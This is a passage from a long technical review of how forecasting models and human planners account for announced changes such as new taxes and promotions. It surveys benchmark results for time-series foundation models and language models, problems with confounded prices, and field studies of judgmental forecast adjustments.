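| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

All the models did worse on Novel futures. The two language models did best overall, although they saw only numbers and placeholder names such as "covariate 1", so they could not use what they knew about servers or traffic. They took around five minutes per series, while most of the pretrained time-series models took less than half a second.

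More past events helped on Novel futures. Claude's skill rose from 24% with one past event to 58% with 64, and Chronos-2's rose from 6% to 35%. Changing several covariates at once made the task harder. Claude's skill fell from 75% with one covariate to 19% with five, below the 27% of t0-gamma, a pretrained time-series model. An announced reform that changes prices, eligibility and deadlines together would therefore be harder to forecast than a change in one of them, even if each had varied in the past.

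The benchmark's novel values lie far outside the past range. For covariates that raise the series, if the largest past factor was 8, the new one is between 13 and 20. A 10% tax is a much smaller step, and the river data suggest that error grows with the distance from past values. In other respects, the benchmark is easier than a real policy change. Its formulas contain no noise, and every covariate affects the outcome. The relation between covariate and outcome also stays the same, so the benchmark tests only whether a model can extend a stable relation.

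### When the planned input is itself a forecast

Operators often know a future input only approximately. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, tested this on electricity demand one day ahead in three datasets. They gave models future inputs such as temperature either exactly or with random noise added. A noise level of 1 corresponds to the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of that input. The table shows the average error for California, where the inputs were temperatures and the contributions of solar and wind power:

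| Future inputs | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 567 | 698 |
| Exact | 550 | 479 | 549 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 618 | 523 | 555 |
| Noise level 1 | 733 | 590 | 572 |
| Noise level 5 | 1,267 | 866 | 846 |

Fine-tuned Chronos-2 was the best model with exact or slightly noisy inputs. TimesNet, a network trained only on the dataset being forecast, lost less accuracy as noise increased and became more accurate than fine-tuned Chronos-2 at noise level 1. Without fine-tuning, Chronos-2 did worse with slightly noisy inputs than with none. In the other two datasets, inputs at noise level 1 still helped all three versions. At level 5, every forecast was worse with the inputs than without them.

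Before relying on a planned input, an operator can run the same comparison on past forecasts, using the values that were available at the time. The study is only indirect evidence for policies because its noise varied independently from hour to hour, while if parliament postpones a tax, the planned price is wrong in the same direction for every month of the delay.

### Observed prices and imposed prices

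A model can have an accurate planned price and plenty of past price changes and still get the effect wrong. Suppose the seller's sales fall by 1.2 units for each unit added to the price, but the seller charges more when demand is high. At a price of 100, the product would sell 116 units in a busy month and 84 in a slack one:

| Month | Price | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 105 | 110 |
| Slack | 95 | 90 |

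In these records, sales are 20 units higher when the price is 10 units higher. A model that learns this association and is given a planned price of 110 will forecast sales of 120. But if the tax sets that price regardless of demand, average sales will be 88.

Statisticians write the first quantity as P(Y | X = x), the distribution of sales in periods when the price happened to be x. The second is P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of sales when somebody sets the price to x. The two differ when a third factor, called a confounder, affects both price and sales, as demand does here. Pretrained models learn to predict series as they occurred, so they estimate the first, but an operator who enters a planned policy wants the second.

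Railway ticket sales show the same problem. Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, trained two ordinary forecasting models on an operator's prices and sales. Both predicted demand for one train quite accurately at the prices the operator had charged. When the researchers raised all the prices by 30%, both predicted that more people would buy tickets. Across the test trains, one model predicted higher demand after a small price rise in 13% of cases, and the other did so in 28%.

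Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, looked for this error in four pretrained models, using artificial series with known effects. In one test, the covariate had no effect on the outcome, but a confounder moved both. For a one-unit increase in the covariate, Chronos-2 predicted a rise of 0.47 in the outcome, and the other three predicted rises of 0.44 to 0.72. When the covariate varied independently of the confounder in the history, all four correctly predicted no effect.

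Giving the models the confounder's future values removed only two thirds of the false effect for Chronos-2 and almost none for TabPFN-TS, although an ordinary regression with those values finds the right effect. A simple classifier could tell from Chronos-2's activations, with 96% accuracy, whether the covariate had varied independently, so the missing information was partly available inside the model.

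### What causal training could add

Causal training teaches a model to estimate the effect of setting an input. Crasson and colleagues first train one model to predict the price T from the context W, such as the route and the day, and another to predict demand Y from the same context. They then train the effect θ(W) to minimize

(Y − m(W) − (T − e(W)) · θ(W))²

where m(W) is the expected demand and e(W) the expected price. The effect therefore comes only from price differences that the context does not explain. In the seller's busy months, the expected price is 105 and expected sales are 110. If the seller once charged 107 in a busy month and sold 107.6 units, the price was 2 above expectation and sales were 2.4 below. That gives the correct effect of −1.2 per unit.

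Crasson and colleagues checked their models' estimates using regression discontinuity, which compares outcomes just on either side of a point where the treatment jumps. For the railway, their models' estimates were 36% closer to the regression discontinuity results than the other models' were, but for a medical dataset they were only 1% closer. Their modelling method assumes that the context includes everything that influences both price and demand. It is also reliable only near prices that the operator has often charged, so it can't determine the effect of an unprecedented policy.

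Bai retrained Chronos-2 on 3,000 artificial series in which the covariate varied independently of the confounder. The retraining took a few minutes and removed about four fifths of the difference between the model's effect estimates from confounded and unconfounded histories, but it raised the average error on an ordinary forecasting benchmark by 47%. A milder version, which changed fewer weights and mixed in series like those from the original training, removed 52% to 61% of the difference and raised the error by 1% to 3%. However, it barely reduced the false effect in the test where the covariate had no effect, from 0.47 to 0.41.

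Retraining may also leave the size of the response wrong. In a wind tunnel where researchers could set the fans, the pretrained models predicted 20% to 50% of the true effect. After the gentler retraining, Chronos-2 predicted 42% to 56% of the effect in the wind tunnel, but 115% to 152% in a second apparatus that used coloured light. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) also reports that models respond too weakly to changed inputs. A short retraining largely corrected this on artificial systems, but classical engineering methods remained clearly better on data measured from real systems.

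Causal training could lower the seller's forecast from 120 to about 88 if past prices varied for reasons unrelated to demand. A price of 110 would still be outside the seller's records, so the forecast would also depend on the effect per unit staying the same at that price.

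## Language models that read an announcement and change a forecast

For the models in the previous section, somebody has to turn the announcement of a planned policy into a number first. A language model can read the announcement alongside the past values. For example, the seller could give it 60 months of sales and the sentence "From 1 January, a new tax will raise this product's price by 10%."

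An ordinary forecaster estimates P(future | history), the distribution of future values given past ones. Forecasting with textual context means estimating

P(future | history, text)

In the seller's case, the text gives the change and its date. The model may also have learned from its training data how customers usually respond to higher prices, which could help it estimate the size of the effect.

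### Direct prompting

The simplest method is direct prompting, which Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Context is Key*. It works like this:

1. The operator writes a prompt with the past values, the text and the future times to forecast.
2. The prompt tells the language model to return a value for each of those times in a fixed format.
3. The operator runs the prompt 25 times. The model's answers vary, so together they form a range of possible futures.

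If 20 of the seller's 25 answers put January sales near 88 and five put them near 100, the forecast includes the possibility that the tax will not go ahead.

### A benchmark that requires the text

Context is Key is a benchmark of 71 tasks in which a forecaster needs the accompanying text to do well. Most of the data are real and cover subjects such as electricity, traffic, unemployment and cash withdrawals. In one task, the text states that a cash machine will be out of service for part of the forecast period, so withdrawals will be zero during that time.

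The score gives extra weight to the period that the text affects. In simplified form it is

score = α × (½ × average error in the affected period + ½ × average error elsewhere + 10 × violation of stated limits)

where α adjusts for the scale of the series. The error compares the whole range of forecasts with the outcome, and lower is better. Suppose a cash machine will be closed for two of the next ten days, and a forecast that misses the notice is wrong by 100 withdrawals on those days and by 5 on the others. Its ordinary average error is 24, but with half of the weight on the closure it is 52.5.

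The table gives average scores on the tasks whose text contains information about the future:

| Forecaster | Reads the text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, direct prompting | Yes | 0.075 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | Yes | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct prompting | Yes | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, direct prompting | Yes | 0.287 |
| Lag-Llama, a pretrained time-series model | No | 0.292 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical method | No | 0.350 |
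| Chronos-Large, a forerunner of Chronos-2 | No | 0.379 |

These results show that a large language model can apply an effect that the text describes. They are weaker evidence that it can estimate an unknown effect, because Williams and colleagues altered the series to match the text in tasks like that of the cash machine. Sales figures after a real tax rise are not altered to match the announcement.

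The language models also occasionally made very large errors. Across all 71 tasks, GPT-4o ranked slightly better on average than Llama 3.1 405B, but its average score was much worse (0.274 against 0.159). In a few tasks, its forecasts missed by more than five times the range of the true values, once after the text used scientific notation. An operator could catch many of these errors by checking each forecast against a plausible range.

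### Newer models and better prompts

The models in that study date from 2024. Ashok, Williams and colleagues later ran the same tasks with newer models in *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025). Adding the text reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 0.457 to 0.108, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.509 to 0.114 and GPT-5.2's from 0.504 to 0.271. Without the text, all three did about as well as Chronos-Large (0.492), so their advantage came from reading the text. These averages are not comparable with those in the original study, where Chronos-Large scored 0.326.

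Ashok and colleagues also tested several changes to the prompt. One asked the model to explain, before forecasting, how the text would affect the forecast. The researchers wrote a correct explanation for each task, had people verify it, and used three language models to compare the tested models' explanations with it. They counted a task as a success if the explanation was right and the text cut the error in the affected period by at least half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 succeeded most often, in 75% of tasks.

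Even the largest models sometimes explained the effect correctly but didn't improve the forecast enough. The researchers call this the execution gap. For example, a model might tell the seller that sales should fall by about 12% and then return a forecast of 97. An operator should therefore check the numbers even when the explanation is sensible. But the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded less often than some much smaller models on this measure, yet it had the lowest error of all 17 models under direct prompting.

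Another prompt included one solved example of the same kind of task, with its history, text and outcome. This reduced the error of GPT-4o by 48% and of Llama 3.1 405B by 25%. It improved GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 4% to 7%, and did not improve Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the newest models no longer needed an example of how the task worked.

Large models are expensive to run on thousands of products, so the researchers also had a small model rate the difficulty of each task and pass the hardest ones to a large model. Sending the hardest 20% to Llama 3.1 405B reduced the average score of a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 0.592 to 0.316.

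### Why adding text often fails to help

On other datasets, models that combine text and numbers often do no better than models that use numbers alone. Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, attribute this partly to the quality of the text. Many datasets pair a time series with news articles or reports that nobody has checked for useful information, so training on them does little to teach a model to use the text.

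Zheng and colleagues define a text as useful if it lowers the expected forecast error, and they built a dataset around this definition:

1. They showed a language model both the past and the future of a series and asked for a plausible scenario that would help someone predict the future part.
2. GPT-5.2 forecast the series with and without the scenario.
3. They discarded the scenario if it made the forecast worse.

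The check is expensive, so it was applied only to the 904 test cases and not to the more than 7 million training scenarios. DoubleCast, which adds a text-reading component to the time-series model Chronos, was trained on those unchecked scenarios. It consistently beat Chronos on the checked cases and also did better on a separate benchmark of real data, so the training scenarios were evidently good enough to teach it to use text.

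The text helped larger language models more than smaller ones on the scenarios that passed the check, but it also harmed them more on the scenarios that failed, so using a larger model does not protect against a misleading announcement.

The test set shows what a model can do with useful text, but not how often real announcements are useful. The language model wrote each scenario after seeing the outcome, whereas a ministry that announces a tax does not know what sales will be in February.

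### Finding the announcement

In all of these tests, the forecaster receives the relevant text. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead tests systems that have to find it. Each of its 279 tasks has a series to forecast and evidence spread over several documents. A research agent searches a shared collection of 10,342 documents and writes a summary, which a separate forecaster uses.

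There are 25 distractors for each task, which the researchers designed to push the forecast in the wrong direction or waste the agent's attention. The examples show what each kind might look like for the seller:

| Kind of distractor | Example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A report on the product's sales in January that contains nothing useful for predicting them |
| Wrong variable | A report that the tax will increase the seller's accounting costs |
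| Wrong entity | A notice that another seller's product will become cheaper in January |
| Wrong period | A notice of an earlier tax rise on the same product |
| False history | A report that sales double every January, which the records contradict |

An agent can reject every distractor by checking it against the task or the past values. The next table shows how much of the evidence each agent recovered and the resulting forecast errors. The two forecasters were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with direct prompting and MoiraiAgent, a forecasting agent that also uses Gemini.

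| Source of the text | Evidence recovered | Error, Gemini | Error, MoiraiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | – | 0.341 | 0.357 |
| Original text, supplied directly | – | 0.253 | 0.228 |
| Codex | 27.9% | 0.336 | 0.322 |
| OpenDR | 4.3% | 0.566 | 0.421 |
| Simple retrieval | 3.9% | 0.610 | 0.548 |
| DrBench | 3.4% | 0.599 | 0.515 |
| Bench2Future | 3.3% | 0.649 | 0.539 |

Both forecasters did worse with four of the five agents than with no text. Those four agents recovered less than 5% of the evidence, and more than 70% of the documents they cited were distractors. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did much better, but it improved the forecast significantly only when combined with MoiraiAgent.

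The agents were most often misled by reports that contradicted the past values, which suggests that they rarely checked what they read against the series. On a subset of tasks, Tang and colleagues removed the distractors from Codex's summaries, which closed about half of the performance gap between those summaries and the correct text. The forecaster did worse when given the right documents without a summary than when given no text.

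Announced changes were harder to find than explanations of the past. Tang and colleagues measured the two separately in 80 tasks that experts wrote around real, unaltered series. Codex found 26% of the evidence about the past but only 16% of the evidence about the future, which includes scheduled maintenance and announced policy changes. A coming change has left no trace in the records, so there is no unusual dip to prompt an agent to search for it.

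The researchers expect real searches to be harder because the open web has conflicting sources, which their synthetic documents lack. But few real documents are written to mislead a forecaster, and a new tax has an official text that an operator can identify. An operator who already knows about the change should put its text in the prompt instead of having the model search for it.

### Revising a baseline forecast

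A language model can also revise a numerical model's baseline forecast instead of making its own. Planners have long done the same by hand with statistical forecasts, and the next section covers their results. This approach also lets a firm keep a forecasting system it has already tested.

Ashok and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the language model repeatedly revises the median of the numerical forecast. In the other, it revises each of the possible futures that the numerical model produced. They combined each version with three numerical models, which gives six combinations:

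| Language model | Direct prompting | Revision, best of six | Revision, worst of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.184 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.285 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.114 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.166 |

The best of the six revision combinations beat direct prompting for 13 of 17 language models, but this comparison favours revision because direct prompting had only one attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, five of the six combinations did worse than direct prompting. Revision improves accuracy mainly for models that forecast poorly on their own. Revising each possible future worked best when the text affected only part of the forecast period, as with a short sales promotion.

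A stronger argument for revision is that an operator can limit and record what the language model does. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, built such a system at the travel company Trip.com. The pretrained model TimesFM makes the baseline. An agent then works on a table with separate columns for past values, the baseline and the revised forecast, and it can change only the last of these. It has four permitted actions:

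- copy the baseline into the revised column
- multiply, add to or cap the values in a range of dates
- replace the values on chosen dates
- apply a list of such changes

A program rejects any edit to the past values, the baseline, or dates outside the forecast. The agent must also record its evidence and confidence for each change. The system's listed checks do not cap the size of a revision, although the agent is prompted to look for implausible ones in its own log.

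Liao and colleagues tested the system on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. The table shows the average error over a 126-day forecast, in rescaled units. Prophet is a statistical forecaster that received the holiday dates, and the row for other days follows from the published figures:

| Period | Prophet | TimesFM baseline | Agent's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 241 | 304 | 28 |
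| Spring Festival | 509 | 743 | 89 |
| Qingming Festival | 199 | 324 | 169 |
| Labour Day | 188 | 516 | 59 |
| Other days | 153 | 204 | 205 |
| All days | 183 | 260 | 186 |

The agent greatly reduced the error on three of the four holidays. On other days it kept the baseline forecast, which was inaccurate, so over the whole period it did no better than Prophet.

These holidays recur every year, and the agent estimated each effect from the year before. For New Year, it divided sales on 1 January 2025 by sales on the next working day and multiplied the baseline by the result, 0.60. The study does not compare the agent with a simple program that copies the previous year's holiday pattern, which might have done nearly as well.

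When a tax is new, the system has no earlier year's effect to copy. Its prompt ranks a user's instructions below all other evidence. It assigns a confidence of 0.3 to a change based only on those instructions, compared with 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree. An operator who wants to multiply the seller's forecast by 0.88 from January would therefore have to supply the elasticity behind that figure as evidence.

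### Separating the direction from the size

*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) splits the revision into two judgments. It uses covariates, such as promotions and weather forecasts, rather than written announcements. Chronos-2 first makes a baseline forecast from past values alone. GPT-5 mini then labels the expected effect of each covariate on each future step as strongly negative, negative, none, positive or strongly positive. After labeling, GPT-5 mini chooses how much to add to the baseline at each step, and steps with the same labels get the same number.

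The system also stores past cases to consult later. Suppose a shop sells more than expected during a promotion on a rainy day. The error alone cannot show whether the model underestimated the promotion or overestimated the effect of the rain. The language model therefore proposes four other sets of labels and calculates the adjustment each would have produced. The system keeps the set that would have come closest to actual sales, if it would also have been more accurate than the baseline.

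On seven datasets, JudgeCast's mean squared error was on average 16.7% lower than the best competing method's. But Chronos-2 received no covariates in this comparison. When the researchers gave it the covariates directly, its error on German electricity prices was 73, compared with 159 for JudgeCast and 224 for the baseline. JudgeCast was more robust to bad inputs. After the researchers shifted the solar and wind forecasts by 12 hours, its error was 186, while Chronos-2's error with covariates rose to 196.

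On a dataset of daily shop sales with promotions, JudgeCast's mean squared error was 29% below the baseline's with stored cases, but no lower than the baseline's without them.

### Learning rules from earlier errors

In *SEER* (Tan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a language model searches for relevant events and then makes the forecast itself, without a numerical baseline to revise. During a learning period, the system compares each forecast with the outcome and writes two kinds of notes. One kind records which searches found useful news and which results were noise. The other gives general causal rules, such as that ordinary computer memory becomes scarcer when manufacturers switch production to high-bandwidth memory. The notes stay fixed during testing.

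The table gives average errors with Claude Opus 4.8 as the forecaster:

| Task | Past values only | With retrieved events | SEER without the causal rules | Full SEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory prices, 6 months ahead | 376.5 | 287.9 | 303.7 | 240.3 |
| Solid-state drive prices, 6 months ahead | 246.7 | 234.5 | 218.6 | 194.2 |
| Electricity demand, 7 days ahead | 1,642 | 1,620 | 1,660 | 1,473 |
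| Temperature, 7 days ahead | 2.88 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.55 |

Most of SEER's advantage over ordinary retrieval comes from the causal rules. Averaged over all tasks, the full system improved on ordinary retrieval by 5% to 11% with four language models, while better searching alone changed the results by −1.5% to +2.6%. Unlike last year's holiday figures, a causal rule may also apply to a new event, because it describes why prices move.

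SEER's date filter removes later news from the search results, but the model may still remember outcomes from its training. Claude showed little sign of this on memory prices, where it did no better than many ordinary forecasters when given only past values. But the tasks mix scheduled changes with surprises, so the gains do not measure how well SEER handles announcements specifically.

### Noticing that a forecast ignores a promotion

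A firm with millions of products might use a language model only to check forecasts and flag those that overlook a coming event. Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Forecast Critic*, tested this at Amazon. They showed five models a plot of past values and a forecast, along with the dates of a past and a coming promotion or holiday, and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. The series were artificial, with 500 examples of each case:

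| Sales during past promotions | Forecast for the coming promotion | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No increase | No spike | Reasonable |
| No increase | Spike | Unreasonable |
| Spike | No spike | Unreasonable |
| Spike | Spike | Reasonable |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. Claude 4.0 Sonnet with reasoning scored 0.77 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.71. All five models did worst in the third case, where the forecast lacks a spike that the past promotion produced. A firm would most want to catch this error, because it leaves the firm short of stock. Models released since this test may do better, although the newer Claude models in it did worse than Claude 3.7.

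Bhan and colleagues also had the models check 1,000 real sales forecasts, this time without information about promotions. Forecasts that a model flagged had a median error 17% to 74% higher than those it accepted. The share flagged ranged from 2% for Llama 4 Maverick to nearly 40% for Claude 4.0 Opus, so how many forecasts a person would have to review depends largely on the model.

If a firm knows its promotion dates, a short program can check more cheaply whether the forecast rises on those days about as much as sales rose in past promotions.

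## How well people adjust forecasts for special events

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical formulas with clinicians' judgment as ways of predicting what people will do. The formulas did at least as well in almost all of the studies he reviewed. But Meehl also described a case in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should override the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to include and this one will obviously affect the man's plans.

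Like the observer who knows about the man's broken leg, a planner who reads that a new tax starts in January knows something relevant to next year's sales, so a judgmental adjustment (a change that a person makes to the baseline forecast) could improve accuracy. The planner's task is harder, though, because the observer can tell from the broken leg whether the man will go out, while the planner has reason to expect lower sales but doesn't know how much lower.

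Meehl warned that people who are allowed to override a formula find too many exceptions to it. Suppose a formula is right in 90 of 100 cases and an observer overrides it in 30 of the 100. Even if the overrides correct 8 of the formula's 10 errors, they also replace 22 correct predictions with wrong ones, and the number of correct predictions falls from 90 to 76.

Most research on this problem concerns sales promotions. A firm knows the dates of its promotions in advance, and its baseline forecast usually doesn't account for them. But promotions recur, so planners normally have earlier ones to learn from, which makes the effects of a promotion easier to forecast than those of a new tax.

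### Laboratory experiments

In an experiment, researchers can set the true effect of an event, so they know what the best forecast would have been. Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, had people forecast series with occasional events such as promotions. They varied the complexity of the regular pattern, the amount of noise, and how noticeable and informative the cue about the event was. They also varied whether people saw a statistical forecast and how it was presented.

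The best way to use such a statistical forecast is to leave it unchanged in normal periods and add the event's effect in periods with a special event. The subjects did nearly the reverse, changing the forecast when it was highly reliable and ignoring it when it would have been an ideal baseline for an adjustment. The forecast improved their accuracy only in some conditions.

*Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* (De Baets and Harvey, 2018) reports two experiments on what kind of statistical forecast helps people account for promotions. In the first, people's forecasts were too low for promotions and too high for normal periods, whether or not they had a statistical forecast. Having one made their forecasts less scattered but did not remove either bias. In the second, the statistical forecast already included the full effect of promotions, which almost eliminated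 the biases and reduced the random error by 20%.

*Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, by Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, reports a later experiment on how people combine an average effect with other information. Management students played forecasters at a company that supplies supermarkets, and were told that promotions there raised sales by 50% on average. For each of 12 products, they then saw 24 periods of sales with one past promotion, a baseline forecast that excluded promotions, and up to four statements about the coming promotion. For example, they might read that it had double the usual budget, or that a celebrity had declined to take part. The statements had no effect on the simulated sales, so the best forecast was close to the baseline plus 50%.

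The 112 students in the analysis forecast a median rise of only 30%. With a baseline of 200 units, that means ordering 260 units when sales will average 300. Before the experiment, the students had estimated the typical effect at 50%, so pessimism about promotions cannot explain the gap. They seem to have set their forecasts between the baseline and the sales in the last promotion.

They also relied too much on that last promotion. When its sales were 10% higher relative to the baseline, they forecast about 2.7% more for the next one. How much more they should have forecast follows from the design. The true effects ranged evenly from 80 to 120 units, which is a variance of 133, while random variation had a standard deviation of 40 or 80 units and so a variance of 1,600 or 6,400. Even if each product's effect had stayed the same from one promotion to the next, the last one would have deserved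 a weight of at most

133/(133 + 1,600) = 7.7%

A 10% difference in its sales should therefore have changed the forecast by less than 0.8%. A planner who expects the next tax rise to have the same effect as the latest one makes the same mistake.

The worthless statements also affected the forecasts, which were about 10% lower when all four were negative than when all four were positive. Executives in the paper's second experiment were also distracted from the average, so the problem was not limited to students.

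### Adjustments in companies

In the largest early field study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. People's adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

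Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that the food company adjusted 91% of its forecasts. At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments lowered the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by 3.6 percentage points. If planners there had made only their downward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. More than a third of their upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, meaning that sales were below the baseline forecast the planner had raised.

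The retailer's upward adjustments raised the MAPE from 32% to 65%, but this is weak evidence of how well its forecasters understood promotions. Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating a level that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out of stock, rather than predicting the most likely sales.

The MAPE also exaggerates the harm from upward adjustments at the other companies. If a planner raises a baseline of 100 to 200 and sales are 100, the error is 100%. If the planner keeps the baseline at 100 and sales are 200, the error is only 50%, although both forecasts are off by 100 units.

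Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, avoided this problem by also measuring errors in units of each product's standard deviation of sales. They studied a manufacturer of household products, with 18,096 weekly forecasts for 169 products from October 2008 to July 2011. Of these, 1,515 were for weeks with a promotion. The table shows the average error before and after planners made an adjustment:

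| Weeks | Direction | Forecasts | Baseline error | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Up | 1,245 | 1.19 | 1.40 |
| Promotion | Down | 185 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| No promotion | Up | 9,446 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| No promotion | Down | 3,959 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The planners did worst on promotions, where they had the clearest reason to intervene. The baseline forecasts came from a method that did not account for promotions, and they typically fell 30% short of actual sales. After adjustment, the forecasts were typically 16% too high. The planners had roughly halved the bias, but the average error still rose because their adjustments varied so much in size.

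A few very large adjustments caused most of the loss in accuracy. Upward adjustments of less than about three standard deviations improved the forecasts for promotion weeks, and most adjustments were in that range. Larger ones, up to almost ten standard deviations, made the forecasts worse. An adjustment that is large at one company may be moderate at another, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that large adjustments help most. Tiny and enormous adjustments are probably both unwise.

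*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, combining about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved bias and accuracy for just over half of the products. This is weak evidence of skill, because tiny changes in random directions would also improve the results for about half. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse.

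The results varied widely between datasets. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a range of 16.5% to 84.4% from an earlier version of the analysis, apparently for the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate. A firm has to measure its own planners' record because the average is a poor guide to any one company.

### Optimism, noise and double counting

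Fildes and Goodwin say upward adjustments did poorly mainly because planners were too optimistic, and enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing reinforced this optimism. They also checked whether planners had misjudged the timing of promotions, for example by expecting extra sales a month too early, but found no evidence of this.

The laboratory results complicate that explanation, because people in the experiments underestimated the effects of promotions. If people were simply optimistic about events, they should have overestimated those effects in the laboratory too. The experiments did not reproduce the embarrassment of running out of stock at a company. In a survey that Fahimnia and colleagues cite, 63.9% of forecasters considered it more costly to forecast too little than too much.

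Fahimnia and colleagues tested this pressure in a laboratory experiment with 313 participants, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. Each participant saw a service-level target, the required chance of not running out of stock, of either 98.5% or 85%. The target should not affect a forecast of demand, but participants with the higher target tended to forecast too much, and more so during promotions. The optimism in company data may therefore be partly a deliberate or half-deliberate safety margin.

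Downward adjustments can also correct a known flaw in simple statistical forecasts. These methods treat a promotion's peak as a lasting change, as they did with the seller's December surge, and planners who know that the promotion is over can lower the forecast. Trapero and colleagues suggest that this is probably why downward adjustments worked so well in weeks without promotions. Their good record is therefore only mildly encouraging for a tax that will lower sales, because estimating a new effect is harder than correcting a known flaw.

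There is good evidence that people also react to noise. At Trapero and colleagues' manufacturer, planners raised the forecast in 57% of the weeks that had no promotion, and those changes slightly increased the average error. Some may have had other good reasons, but it is unlikely that most weeks were special. In the companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed, planners studied the latest sales movements and often ignored older data. Some fitted their statistical methods to only six months of sales, which made the baseline worse and gave them more to adjust. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that planners change more of the forecasts they see early in review meetings, before they tire. If planners were responding only to special events, their changes would not be concentrated at the start of the meeting.

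In the combined data, Fildes and colleagues found little sign that planners effectively used relevant information that the statistical method lacked. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or predicted little. Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention one such cue, a large error in the previous forecast, in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data. Reacting to that error carries one month's noise into the next forecast, as a full intercept correction does.

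Double counting means allowing twice for the same effect. It can happen in several ways:

- The baseline already includes promotions, and the planner adds their effect again.
- The planner starts from the average effect of past promotions and adds something for a celebrity, although many of those promotions had celebrities too.
- The planner raises the forecast to avoid running out, and a colleague then adds safety stock to it.

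Evidence is mixed on whether people adjust too much when a forecast already includes the event's effect. Fahimnia and colleagues summarize a 2023 study by Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes in which people working with forecasts from a promotion model often misinterpreted the information and adjusted too much. In De Baets and Harvey's second experiment, by contrast, people who received forecasts that included the promotion effect showed almost no bias. The results may differ because of how clearly people understood what the baseline contained. An operator can easily guard against this error by labelling the forecast, for instance "includes the tax from 1 January".

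### Remedies

Fildes and Goodwin recommend that planners record a reason for every adjustment and review the large errors afterwards. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. The record becomes useful when somebody compares the reasons with outcomes, because a reason can be plausible without helping to predict sales, as the statements in the promotion experiment were. The comparison might show, for example, that sales have never been higher when planners wrote "bigger budget".

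They also suggest software that shows planners similar past events. In a structured version, the planner lists comparable events, rates how similar each one is and derives the estimate from their outcomes. If three comparable tax rises had lowered sales by 8%, 11% and 14%, the planner would start from a drop of 11%. The experiments support using several cases, because people give a single recent one too much weight. Displaying an average may not be enough, since the students had one and their forecasts drifted away from it. When an event has no close precedent, the planner also has to judge which cases are comparable.

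Setting a minimum size for adjustments mainly saves time, because it removes many of the small ones. The drug company's 17 forecast review meetings a month took about 80 hours of managers' time, and small adjustments did little for accuracy. Planners might exaggerate adjustments to get past the minimum, so a firm would have to watch for that. A maximum size is riskier where changes are foreseeable, because a new law may justify a larger adjustment than any before it. Having a second person check very large adjustments makes more sense.

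Another approach replaces part of the judgment with a model. Trapero and colleagues added past promotions to a simple statistical forecast. In outline, their model is

sales in week t = current level + b₀ · P_t + b₁ · P_(t−1) + … + error

where P is 1 in a week with a promotion and 0 otherwise. The coefficients b₀, b₁ and so on let the effect change as the promotion continues. In test weeks with promotions, the model's average error was 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the baseline and 1.12 for the planners.

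A statistical test showed that the planners' forecasts still contained information that the model's did not. A weighted combination of the two, with different weights for moderate and extreme adjustments, was more accurate than either forecast alone or a plain average of them. But before a product's first promotion, b₀ is unidentified, like the effect of a new tax.

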